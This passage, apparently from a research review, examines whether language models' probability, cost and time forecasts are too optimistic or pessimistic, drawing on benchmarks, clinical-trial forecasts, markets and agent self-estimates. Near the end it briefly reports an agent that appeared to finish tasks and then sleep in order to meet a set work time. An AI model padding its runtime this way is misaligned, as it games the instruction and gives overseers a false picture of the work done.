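| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro, which Cho and Koshiyama label optimistic, have slightly gloomier combined estimates than Sonnet, which they label pessimistic. Differences of a point or less are too small to rank these three models, but the labels do not rank them either. The combined estimates of all six models lie within about 5 points of each other, while their Skews span almost 21. The models roughly agree on how the scenarios will turn out and differ mainly in the total probability they assign to the two outcomes.

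Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize the problem. They describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both answers rather than favoring good news, and they reserve the term "classical optimism" for models that average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, which none of the six does. Haiku and Gemini Pro would count as pessimistic by the same standard, though Haiku only barely. Cho and Koshiyama also call Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate because they average close to 50, but nothing in the study establishes 50 as the right answer.

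Skew still matters to a manager who asks only one question. GPT-5.4-mini's success estimates average 57.3%, while its failure estimates imply a 44.2% chance of success. Asking "will this work?" gets an answer about 13 points more favorable than asking "will this fail?" The effect is reversed for Sonnet, whose success estimates average 43.4% while its failure estimates imply 51.1%. OptimismBench thus shows that these models' probabilities are inconsistent, and that the size and direction of the inconsistency vary by model, but it cannot show that fourteen of sixteen models are optimistic.

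### Recommendations and ratings of risk

Cho and Koshiyama also piloted two other tasks with seven models and ten scenarios. In the first, models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. In the second, they rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks. Six of the seven models had negative Skews for recommendations, from −13 to −70, and all seven had positive Skews for significance, from +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they recommend and optimistic when they weigh opportunities against risks, so a model's bias can reverse with the task.

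The rearranged formula suggests that a large Skew doesn't necessarily indicate caution or optimism. Llama 3.3-70B had a recommendation Skew of −69.6, which means that its ratings of the action and the alternative totaled about 30, so both were low. A strong preference for waiting would produce a low rating for the action and a high one for waiting, and the total could be close to 100. Similarly, Qwen3-Next-80B had a significance Skew of +42.3, which means that its ratings of opportunities and risks totaled about 142, so it rated both as important.

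Such ratings also need not total 100. In one scenario, a city council can approve a bike lane proposal as written or set it aside for further study. A sensible adviser might reject both options and suggest amending the proposal. The pilot does not show whether a company would get a more cautious assessment by asking for a recommendation instead of a probability.

### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions. Cho and Koshiyama compared the base and chat versions of eleven models to see how post-training affects Skew.

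| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
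| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

After post-training, skew fell in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. Each comparison keeps the architecture and original training fixed, so this is good evidence that post-training changes the total of the two answers, and that different companies' methods change it in different directions. The evidence for particular models is weaker, because only 58–63% of replies from the two Llama-3.1 base models and about 11% of those from the Mistral base model were in a usable format. Models in one family also share training methods, so the five Qwen results are not independent.

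Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's post-training rewards helpfulness more, while Qwen's gives more weight to truthfulness. The changes in the table do not show that either method made a model more optimistic, because a rise in Skew could come from higher success estimates, higher failure estimates or both. Post-training did not reliably improve consistency either. The average total moved closer to 100% in five of the eleven models and further away in six. Llama-3.2-1B improved from about 66% to 107%, while Gemma-2-2b went from about 83% to 136%.

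### Other reasons for totals above or below 100%

Earlier researchers had used the same check without treating it as a sign of optimism. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured a forecaster's inconsistency partly by how far the total was from 100%, ignoring whether it was above or below. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, gave models claims and their negations, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o's total was more than 5 points away from 100% for 82% of the pairs and more than 15 points away for 46%. Most of these claims are not obviously good or bad news for anyone, so models can be badly inconsistent without favoring good outcomes. Freedman and Toni did not record the direction, so their figures do not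 show whether the totals tended to be too high, as they were for most models in OptimismBench.

One possible cause of high totals is a tendency to agree with whatever is asked, which leads a model to rate both success and failure too high. Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates optimism from this tendency, but agreeing with both questions produces a positive Skew, just as disagreeing with both would produce a negative one.

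Language models can favor either "yes" or "no" when answering yes-or-no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned toward "no" whatever that answer implied. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". If similar biases affect numerical estimates, they could explain why the sign of Skew varies by model, though neither study tested this on OptimismBench.

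Converting words into numbers could have a similar effect. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "likely" and "unlikely", and that the difference may be larger for negative expressions. A model that considers success likely and failure unlikely might then give numbers that are too high for both. In a written report, the difference can also make a risk seem smaller than the model estimated. For example, a model might describe a data breach with a 30% chance as "unlikely", and a manager might take that to mean 20%.

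Simple caution about extreme numbers would not explain high totals. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on weather and political events and found patterns of inconsistency similar to those in people. The explanation they favor is that a forecaster in effect draws a small sample of *N* imagined cases and combines it with a prior that pulls the answer toward 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the pull, the average estimate is:

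estimate = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With *N* = 10 and β = 2, an underlying 80% chance of success becomes 71%, and a 20% chance of failure becomes 29%. The two answers total 100%, so Skew is 0, even though the forecaster is 9 points too pessimistic about a likely success. If the chance of success were 20%, the same forecaster would be 9 points too optimistic. The total exceeds 100% only if both answers are pulled toward high numbers.

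### Scenarios that include numbers

OptimismBench also has 15 questions that state or imply the correct probability. One concerns a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants, and another asks for the chance that a card is a heart. Every model gave the right figure, so average Skew was 0. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

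These questions show that models can repeat a number or do a simple calculation. Assessing a company is harder because the base rate comes with details that suggest a different outcome. The Israeli curriculum expert knew the base rate and still ignored it. To learn whether a model would do better, researchers would have to give it a base rate together with a persuasive plan and measure how far its estimate moved from the base rate.

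Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested an intermediate case, in which the prompt contains evidence but the model has to draw conclusions from it. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often the sources were right before. It must estimate the chance of closure, the chance that one newspaper is careful rather than careless, and the chance of closure in each case. Probability theory requires these answers to fit together:

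P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

With the correct values, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question separately, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another.

The seven models were newer than those in OptimismBench. The simpler check was whether the probabilities of all the possibilities totaled 100%, and every model's median error was at most 2 percentage points. On the harder check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 points on average. Other models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. These differences don't show that either model is optimistic or pessimistic, because most of the comparisons involved neutral claims, such as which company publishes an author's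 books, though some concerned bad news, such as a pump failing within 30 days.

The better results could come from the newer models or from the evidence in the prompts, since Potash changed both. Either way, the large inconsistencies in OptimismBench may not carry over to a current model that reads a company's actual records. Inconsistency is also a useful warning sign. In every model that Potash tested, the average error was about two to five times as large for badly mismatched answers as for closely matching ones. Part of this is arithmetic, because when two answers imply different probabilities for the same event, at least one must be wrong. A manager can compare paired answers without knowing the truth, but the comparison will miss answers that are consistently too favorable.

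### One added sentence

Cho and Koshiyama also measured how far a single sentence could move an estimate. For a startup that might run out of money, the favorable sentence was that it had kept several customers through multiple contracts. The unfavorable one was that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. Across the scenarios, a favorable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet.

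A forecaster should respond to such facts, and without known outcomes nobody can tell whether 20 points is too much. Nobody established that the favorable and unfavorable sentences were equally informative, so the larger effect of good news is not evidence of optimism either. The result matters for organizations mainly because a company usually writes the documents that the model is given. If the company mentions its loyal customers and leaves out its rising expenses, the assessment may become much more favorable even if the model is not biased toward optimism. This fits Liu and Kirshner's finding that a positive narrative contributed to GPT-4's optimism.

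Models sometimes move their estimates in the wrong direction when the evidence changes. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models versions of a scenario with increasingly strong evidence, which should have moved the estimates steadily up or down. In English, the estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. A manager who adds modest good news to a plan might therefore see the model's estimate fall.

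It made little difference whose plan the models were assessing. Cho and Koshiyama described the person in the scenario as a stranger, as "you" or as a close friend of the user, and the estimates of the two models they tested changed by less than 2 points. They take this to rule out sycophancy, but their prompts did not tell the model what answer the user hoped for. A later section covers experiments whose prompts do. The result does not conflict with Liu and Kirshner's, because all three versions were about a person.

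A better test for optimism would keep the event the same and change only whether it is good news. Suppose a model reads a weather report and estimates the chance of rain on Saturday, once for a farmer whose crops need water and once for a couple planning an outdoor wedding. If it gives the farmer 60% and the couple 50%, it has shifted 10 points toward good news. The true chance of rain is the same in both cases, so nobody needs to know it to detect the bias. The question is also the same both times, so a habit of saying yes would cancel out.

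### Good and bad news about patients

A medical experiment that tracked direction found pessimism rather than optimism. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive care records to ask Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, for the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's history and the model's earlier estimate fixed, then added evidence that the patient's breathing had worsened or improved by a matching amount.

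| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 19.7 points |

Bad news moved the estimates more than good news at every strength of evidence. The limits of the scale could explain part of the difference, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this adjustment, subtle good news had a slightly larger effect than subtle bad news, but bad news still had the larger effect when the evidence was moderate or strong.

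That might be sensible, because a sharp drop in a patient's oxygen level could be more informative than an equally large rise, and a good doctor would then also react more to the drop. The model also forecast poorly. When Zeng and Zhang compared its estimates with what happened, it ranked a case that led to ventilation above one that didn't about 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their result shows that a model can react more strongly to bad news, but it is little evidence of how a more capable model would assess a company.

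Zeng and Zhang also changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt, keeping the patient's current condition the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points on average. In a similar test on patients who might need drugs to support their blood pressure, the increase was 24 points. If models treat company reports in the same way, a favorable or harsh assessment from last year could bias this year's in the same direction.

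## Model forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasts about real clinical trials can be checked, unlike forecasts about an invented clothing store, because a public registry records whether each trial was completed or stopped early. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models forecast whether 675 cancer trials would be completed and compared the answers with the registry. All four models were too pessimistic on average.

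### Cancer trials

The trials were in Phase 3, the large and expensive stage that usually comes before a drug's approval. They resemble company projects in that each has a sponsor, a plan and a recruitment target, and can run out of money. Fezzi used trials that started after 2015 and had posted results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The prompt described the disease, treatments, type of sponsor, design, number of patients and eligibility rules, but left out the title and registry number. The model estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the trial would be completed. Of the trials, 509 (75.4%) were completed and 166 stopped early.

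| Model | Average forecast | Signed error | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −9.6 points | 9.6 points | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −4.0 points | 6.4 points | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −6.0 points | 8.3 points | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −8.1 points | 21.9 points | 0.223 |

Completion is the good outcome here, so a negative signed error means the forecasts were too pessimistic. The errors are unlikely to be due to chance, because even the smallest, GPT-5.5's, is almost three times its standard error (which can be calculated from the Brier score).

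The expected calibration error can never be smaller than the signed error without its minus sign, and the two are equal only when no bin errs in the opposite direction. For Claude they are equal to the decimal shown, so practically all of its miscalibration was pessimism. DeepSeek's problem was mostly overconfidence. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.185 that a constant forecast of 75.4% would have earned. Claude had the best Brier score and also the largest bias, so a sponsor who chose a model by Brier score alone would have picked the gloomiest of the four. (Recalibration, which a later section covers, brings all four averages close to the observed rate.)

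A forecast based on past completion rates would have erred in the other direction. Of 1,691 similar trials that started by 2015, 84.2% were completed. Applying that rate to the newer trials would have been too optimistic by 8.8 percentage points.

### What the models already knew

The signed errors in the table do not come from true forecasts, because the models' training data could have included the trials' outcomes. Every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude's training data ended, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's ended.

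The enrolment figure in the prompt was a clue to whether a trial had been completed or stopped. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled. Trials that enrolled only about half their planned patients had usually stopped. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned patients, and the median completed trial 102%. Fezzi measured how much this reveals with the AUC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A simple statistical model trained on the older trials scored 0.716 with the enrolment figure and 0.556 without it.

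The language models lost much less when Fezzi removed enrolment, between 0.024 and 0.051, partly because they could often identify the trial. Given only the design, Claude produced the exact eight-digit registry number, which nobody can guess from a description, for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. When the prompt contained only the registry number and title, the models ranked the trials about as well as from the full design.

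The models often recalled the outcomes incorrectly. Of the trials that a model recalled as stopped, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had actually been completed. Wrongly recalling that a trial was stopped would lower a forecast, so recall errors may explain some of the pessimism. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of pessimistic judgment.

The sample may not represent all Phase 3 trials either. It leaves out trials that were still running in October 2026, so it probably contains too many stopped trials, which tend to finish sooner. If so, the models are more pessimistic than they appear. But the prompt listed withdrawal as well as termination as alternatives to completion, and the sample contains no withdrawn trials. A model that allowed for withdrawals would appear too pessimistic here even if its forecasts were right for trials in general.

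Completion also differs from success, because a trial can run exactly as planned and show that the drug does not work. Among the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's wider data set, poor results for the drug were the stated reason in only 15.7%, compared with trouble recruiting patients in 28.1% and administrative, business or funding problems in 16.6%. This makes the study more useful to a manager, because it tests predictions of whether a project will finish more than predictions of whether a medicine works.

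The result does not rule out a rival prediction. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) predicts that models will overestimate the success of clinical trials, because journals favor positive results and models learn from journals. It proposes a test on 200 to 500 trials, and predicts that models will give the failed ones too high a probability of success. But any forecaster would show that pattern unless it gave every failed trial a probability of exactly zero, because a failure counts as 0 and no forecast can be lower. To detect optimism, researchers would have to average the signed error over the successful trials as well.

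### Trials that ended after training

Checking the newest items separately is a common safeguard against memorized answers, but Fezzi shows that it can fail when items are dated by when their results were posted. Sponsors post results a median of 12 months after a trial ends, so models could already know the outcomes of trials with results posted in 2025 or later. Claude identified 66% of these trials by registry number, almost the same share as for the whole sample.

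Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials whose status became final on or after December 1, 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. Gemini's data ran to March 2026 and Claude's to June 2026, so only the 43 trials that became final from July 2026 onward were new to all three models. DeepSeek's developer does not state a date. All AUCs in the table are without the enrolment figure.

| Model | Original 675 trials | Final from December 2025 | Final from July 2026 |
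|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

All four models ranked the later trials less accurately. On the 136 trials, only Claude and GPT-5.5 did clearly better than guessing. The July column includes only 9 stopped trials, so Claude's 0.824 could easily be several points too high or too low.

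Memory does not seem to explain Claude's lead over the other models. If it did, Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 should have been largest on the 93 trials that ended between December 2025 and June 2026, which only Claude could have been trained on. Its lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have been trained on.

Fezzi reports how well the models ranked these later trials, measured by AUC, but not the models' average forecasts. AUC would stay the same if a model lowered every forecast by 20 points, so it can't show whether the pessimism persists for outcomes the models have never seen.

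### Forecasting questions and prediction markets

Tests on general news questions use more recent events, but they mostly report the size of the error. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. The events opened and closed between March and June 2026, after the models' training data ended or, if that date was unavailable, after their release. The newest models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both older than the versions Potash tested. The models could search a news archive that stopped at the date of each forecast.

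Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for all possible answers to a question, so an even split on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 rather than the usual 0.25. Splitting the probability equally among the answers to every question scored 0.771. With research tools and no notes from earlier dates, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.554 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.589, while market prices scored 0.498. Without the tools, the two models scored 0.650 and 0.725. The market is a demanding comparison because traders may have information that was never in the archive, and because the test excluded events for which market prices already put the right answer close to certain.

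Models that answer from memory alone do little better than the base rate. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models Polymarket questions without search, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) collected forecasts before each of the tournament's 104 matches, so the models could not have memorized the results. The four models made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration. Results from mid-2025 are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on questions from 2024 and still trailed a group of experts. That score can't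 be compared with the ones above because the questions differ in difficulty.

None of these scores shows whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. For many of the questions that distinction would mean little, as when one team's win is the other's defeat.

### Why a lean toward "yes" is not optimism

One study of general questions does report whether models' forecasts were too high or too low. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast. The average error was +0.071 for Claude Sonnet, +0.118 for GPT-4o and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so all three overestimated the probability of "yes" on average. The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro flagged 27% of them as ones whose answers the models had probably seen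 in training.

As with the consumer-price question in the first section, "yes" is not always the good answer: a Metaculus question may be about a vaccine or a war. If *g* is the share of questions on which "yes" is the good outcome, and the model overrates "yes" by the same amount *b* on every question, then

optimism = g × b − (1 − g) × b = (2g − 1) × b

Spiro's averages show a lean toward "yes", but they don't show whether the forecasts are too optimistic, because they don't separate good outcomes from bad ones. A model that leans 10 points toward "yes" is on average 6 points too optimistic if "yes" is good news on 80% of the questions, 6 points too pessimistic if it is good news on 20%, and neither if it is good news on half.

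If a model behaves as in OptimismBench, a manager would get a more hopeful answer by asking "Will we finish by June?" than by asking "Will we miss the June deadline?"

### Forecasts of dates

Asking for a date avoids the yes-or-no problem, and predicting a welcome event too late is a pessimistic error. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when particular scientific advances would be published. For advances published after their training data ended, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average. The mean error was 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35.9 months for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid receptors that was published in December 2025.

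Part of this result comes from the test's design. Wu and colleagues built the questions from advances that had appeared by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the right answer always fell within about seven months after that. A forecast could be years too late but only a few months too early. The test also excluded advances that a model expected in 2026 but that still haven't happened, so those overly optimistic forecasts were not counted.

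A company that checks its delivery forecasts can make the same mistake by looking only at finished projects. This leaves out the projects that are running late, so reasonable forecasts will seem too cautious.

The models also had to predict whether an advance would happen at all. All of them scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

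### Startups, earnings and share prices

Few results about businesses show whether models' forecasts were too high or too low. The clearest comes from *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), which tested three of Google's models on predicting whether startups would raise a Series A, usually a young company's first large round of venture capital. The startups had launched a product on the website Product Hunt between 2019 and 2025. Of the 6,753 launches used to compare the models, 53 (0.78%) led to a Series A within 18 months.

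Gemini 2.5 Flash was too optimistic, with an average probability of 1.3%, which implies about 88 successes. The newer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too pessimistic, both averaging 0.5%, which implies about 34. These errors are directional biases, because the averages are too high or too low, although Ihlamur and colleagues call them overconfidence and underconfidence. They suggest, but did not test, that Google's later training may have overcorrected an earlier fault.

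The prompt told the models that only 0.78% of launches succeed, so the experiment measures how far their forecasts moved from that base rate. They moved by less than a percentage point, but one model still predicted two-thirds more successes than there were, and the others about a third fewer. The prompt included vote counts, team size and the quarter of the launch, but no names or descriptions, so the models could hardly have recognized a company. It also left out the kind of persuasive story that a manager's business plan would contain. Most of the outcomes are old enough that the models' training data could have covered the investment boom of 2020 and 2021. An earlier system for predicting startup success, *CrunchLLM* (2025), left calibration to future work.

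For company earnings, the available comparison is with professional analysts' forecasts. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 small, freely downloadable models read American companies' quarterly reports and predict the next quarter's earnings per share. The models were slightly more pessimistic than the analysts. On average, their forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts for the same company, and all 13 models averaged below the 50th.

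Wang and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts with actual earnings, but they measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models were too pessimistic. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) examined analysts' forecasts of annual earnings for American companies from 2012 to 2019 and found them persistently too optimistic, though less so as the earnings announcement approached. A forecast slightly below the analysts' could therefore still be too high.

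Whether the models leaned low or high depended on the form of answer requested. Both versions of the prompt included the analysts' average, but when the models had to state an adjustment to it instead of their own forecast, their mean position rose from the 43rd percentile to the 54th, and their error against actual earnings grew. A small change in what a manager asks for could likewise turn a cautious estimate into a hopeful one.

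The filings date from 2001 to 2024, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that forecasts of companies' capital spending were accurate partly because the models had memorized outcomes. That part of the accuracy disappeared for periods after the training data ended, though some predictive power remained.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) avoids that problem by recording live daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, all three recommendations were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The majority recommendation matched the stock's direction over roughly the next month 59.9% of the time.

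The models rarely recommended "sell" when they took a side, but this doesn't establish strong optimism, because a recommendation doesn't show what probability they assigned to a gain. If a stock has a 60% chance of rising, "buy" is a sensible answer every day, although it will be wrong 40% of the time. Zhang also left out every "hold", the answer a cautious model would give when the outlook was unclear.

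They do show that asking a second model adds little. Zhang estimates how many independent opinions three models are worth from the average correlation ρ between their errors:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The correlation was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. In Spiro's data it was 0.77, which gives about 1.2 by the same formula. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share. In the cancer study, the average of the four models would still have been about 7 points too pessimistic, and it ranked the trials less well than Claude alone.

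### Project costs, delivery dates and replications

There is little published evidence on the forecasts that managers most often want. No published study appears to compare a language model's forecasts of construction costs or software delivery dates with the actual results and report whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Work on software has concentrated on story points, the units programming teams use to rate how much effort a task will take. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) is one example. Story points don't give a completion date, and because they are human estimates, a model that reproduces them perfectly will also reproduce any optimism the team had.

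In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), academics traded contracts on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The market prices were too optimistic about how often the findings would replicate. There is apparently no equivalent result for language models. The same questions would make a clean test of one, because successful replication is plainly the good outcome, at least for the original authors.

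Cost data exist for completed construction projects, but there are no model forecasts to score against them. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports cost overruns for 11,011 projects of 23 types, measured from the final decision to invest. The average overrun ranges from 1% for solar farms to 233% for nuclear waste storage. Researchers could give a model the plan as it stood on the day of the decision, ask it to forecast the final cost, and subtract the actual cost. They would need projects that finished after the model's training, because the model has probably read about the famous overruns. They would also need to wait for the slow projects to finish. If they scored the projects approved in a given year as soon as the first few were finished, the slowest would be missing, and a realistic forecast would look too pessimistic.

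## Agents' predictions of their own time, cost and success

Like the thesis students, an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) can make predictions about its own work. Agents tend to underestimate how much text they will process, but overestimate how many minutes they will take and how likely they are to succeed.

### The budget that remains

Providers charge for an agent's work by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can estimate the remaining cost of a task. They recorded an agent doing a task, then replayed the record to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model gave a range for the remaining cost or said it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the model made these estimates during the replay, the tokens it used for them did not add to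 the cost of the task.

Suppose a run uses 2,000 tokens, 800 of them in the first four steps. After step four, the correct estimate of the tokens remaining is 1,200. A predicted range of 700 to 1,000 is optimistic because it is too low, and a range of 1,400 to 1,600 is cautious because it is too high.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four settings. A box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, and repairs to real software had budgets in tokens. The fourth setting, Warehouse, simulates 24 weeks at a manufacturing firm, and the model estimates spending, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates missed on the optimistic side more often than on the cautious side. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to an even balance, and weaker models were more optimistic. In successful runs, the predicted range contained the actual amount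 used at most about half of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro in Warehouse), and Qwen3-235B's range never contained it on the search questions.

Lin and colleagues count the misses in each direction but do not average their size, so a manager cannot turn the result into a percentage uplift like the British ones for roads and railways. In Warehouse, they also compared the models with simple extrapolation. If a firm spends $30,000 in the first 3 of 12 rounds, extrapolation predicts another $90,000. The models usually predicted storage space better than extrapolation did, but the results for spending were mixed.

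The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their answer only in the final fifth. Stopping each run at the first answer of "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

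Predictions made before the work begins err in the same direction. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many tokens they would use to repair software, and all of them tended to underestimate. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, compared with 0.77 between the thesis students' best estimates and the time they actually took.

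Costs are hard to predict partly because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens in each of ten steps writes 10,000 but rereads 45,000, not counting the files it opens. The models predicted the tokens they would write better than the tokens they would read. But rereading can't explain the results in BAGEN, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens at each step. Costs also vary by chance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same task four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. This variation makes individual predictions less accurate but doesn't explain why they are usually too low.

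### The time a task takes

Forecasts of time usually err the other way. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming, spreadsheet and web work, and automated research. The agents did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit. Each agent used its developer's own software, Claude Code for Fable 5.1 and Codex for the other two.

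| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | factor of 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | factor of 2.6 |

The last two columns give signed and absolute error as ratios. Fable's forecasts were 1.3 times too long on average, but a typical forecast was too long or too short by a factor of 2.6. Dividing every forecast by 1.3 would remove the average bias but leave most of the error.

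A small average bias can also be luck. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild computer programs from scratch. Neither agent could tell long tasks from short ones, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, so it seemed well calibrated, but it just happened to work at a pace close to its guess. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs averaged 17.5.

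Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found larger errors on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Garikaparthi gives the overall range as 4 to 7 times, but this excludes the two small open models also tested, which tended to underestimate. Their median estimates were 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, and neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the actual times.

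Garikaparthi also gave agents six longer jobs, such as building a web page or debugging a project. The agents' estimates beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterward, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for jobs that had taken 10 minutes.

Models have no internal clock and must infer the time from whatever evidence they see. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the record of the run, and by a factor of 5.38 when timestamps and other clues were removed. An agent can still keep to a schedule even if it can't forecast one. When told to work for a set time, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of that time. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records were clear enough to tell, it appeared to finish the task and then slept.

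### Why cost and time forecasts disagree

An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its time in the same forecast if it assumes that it works more slowly than it does. Ignoring the time spent waiting for tools, time is the number of tokens divided by the speed of writing them, so:

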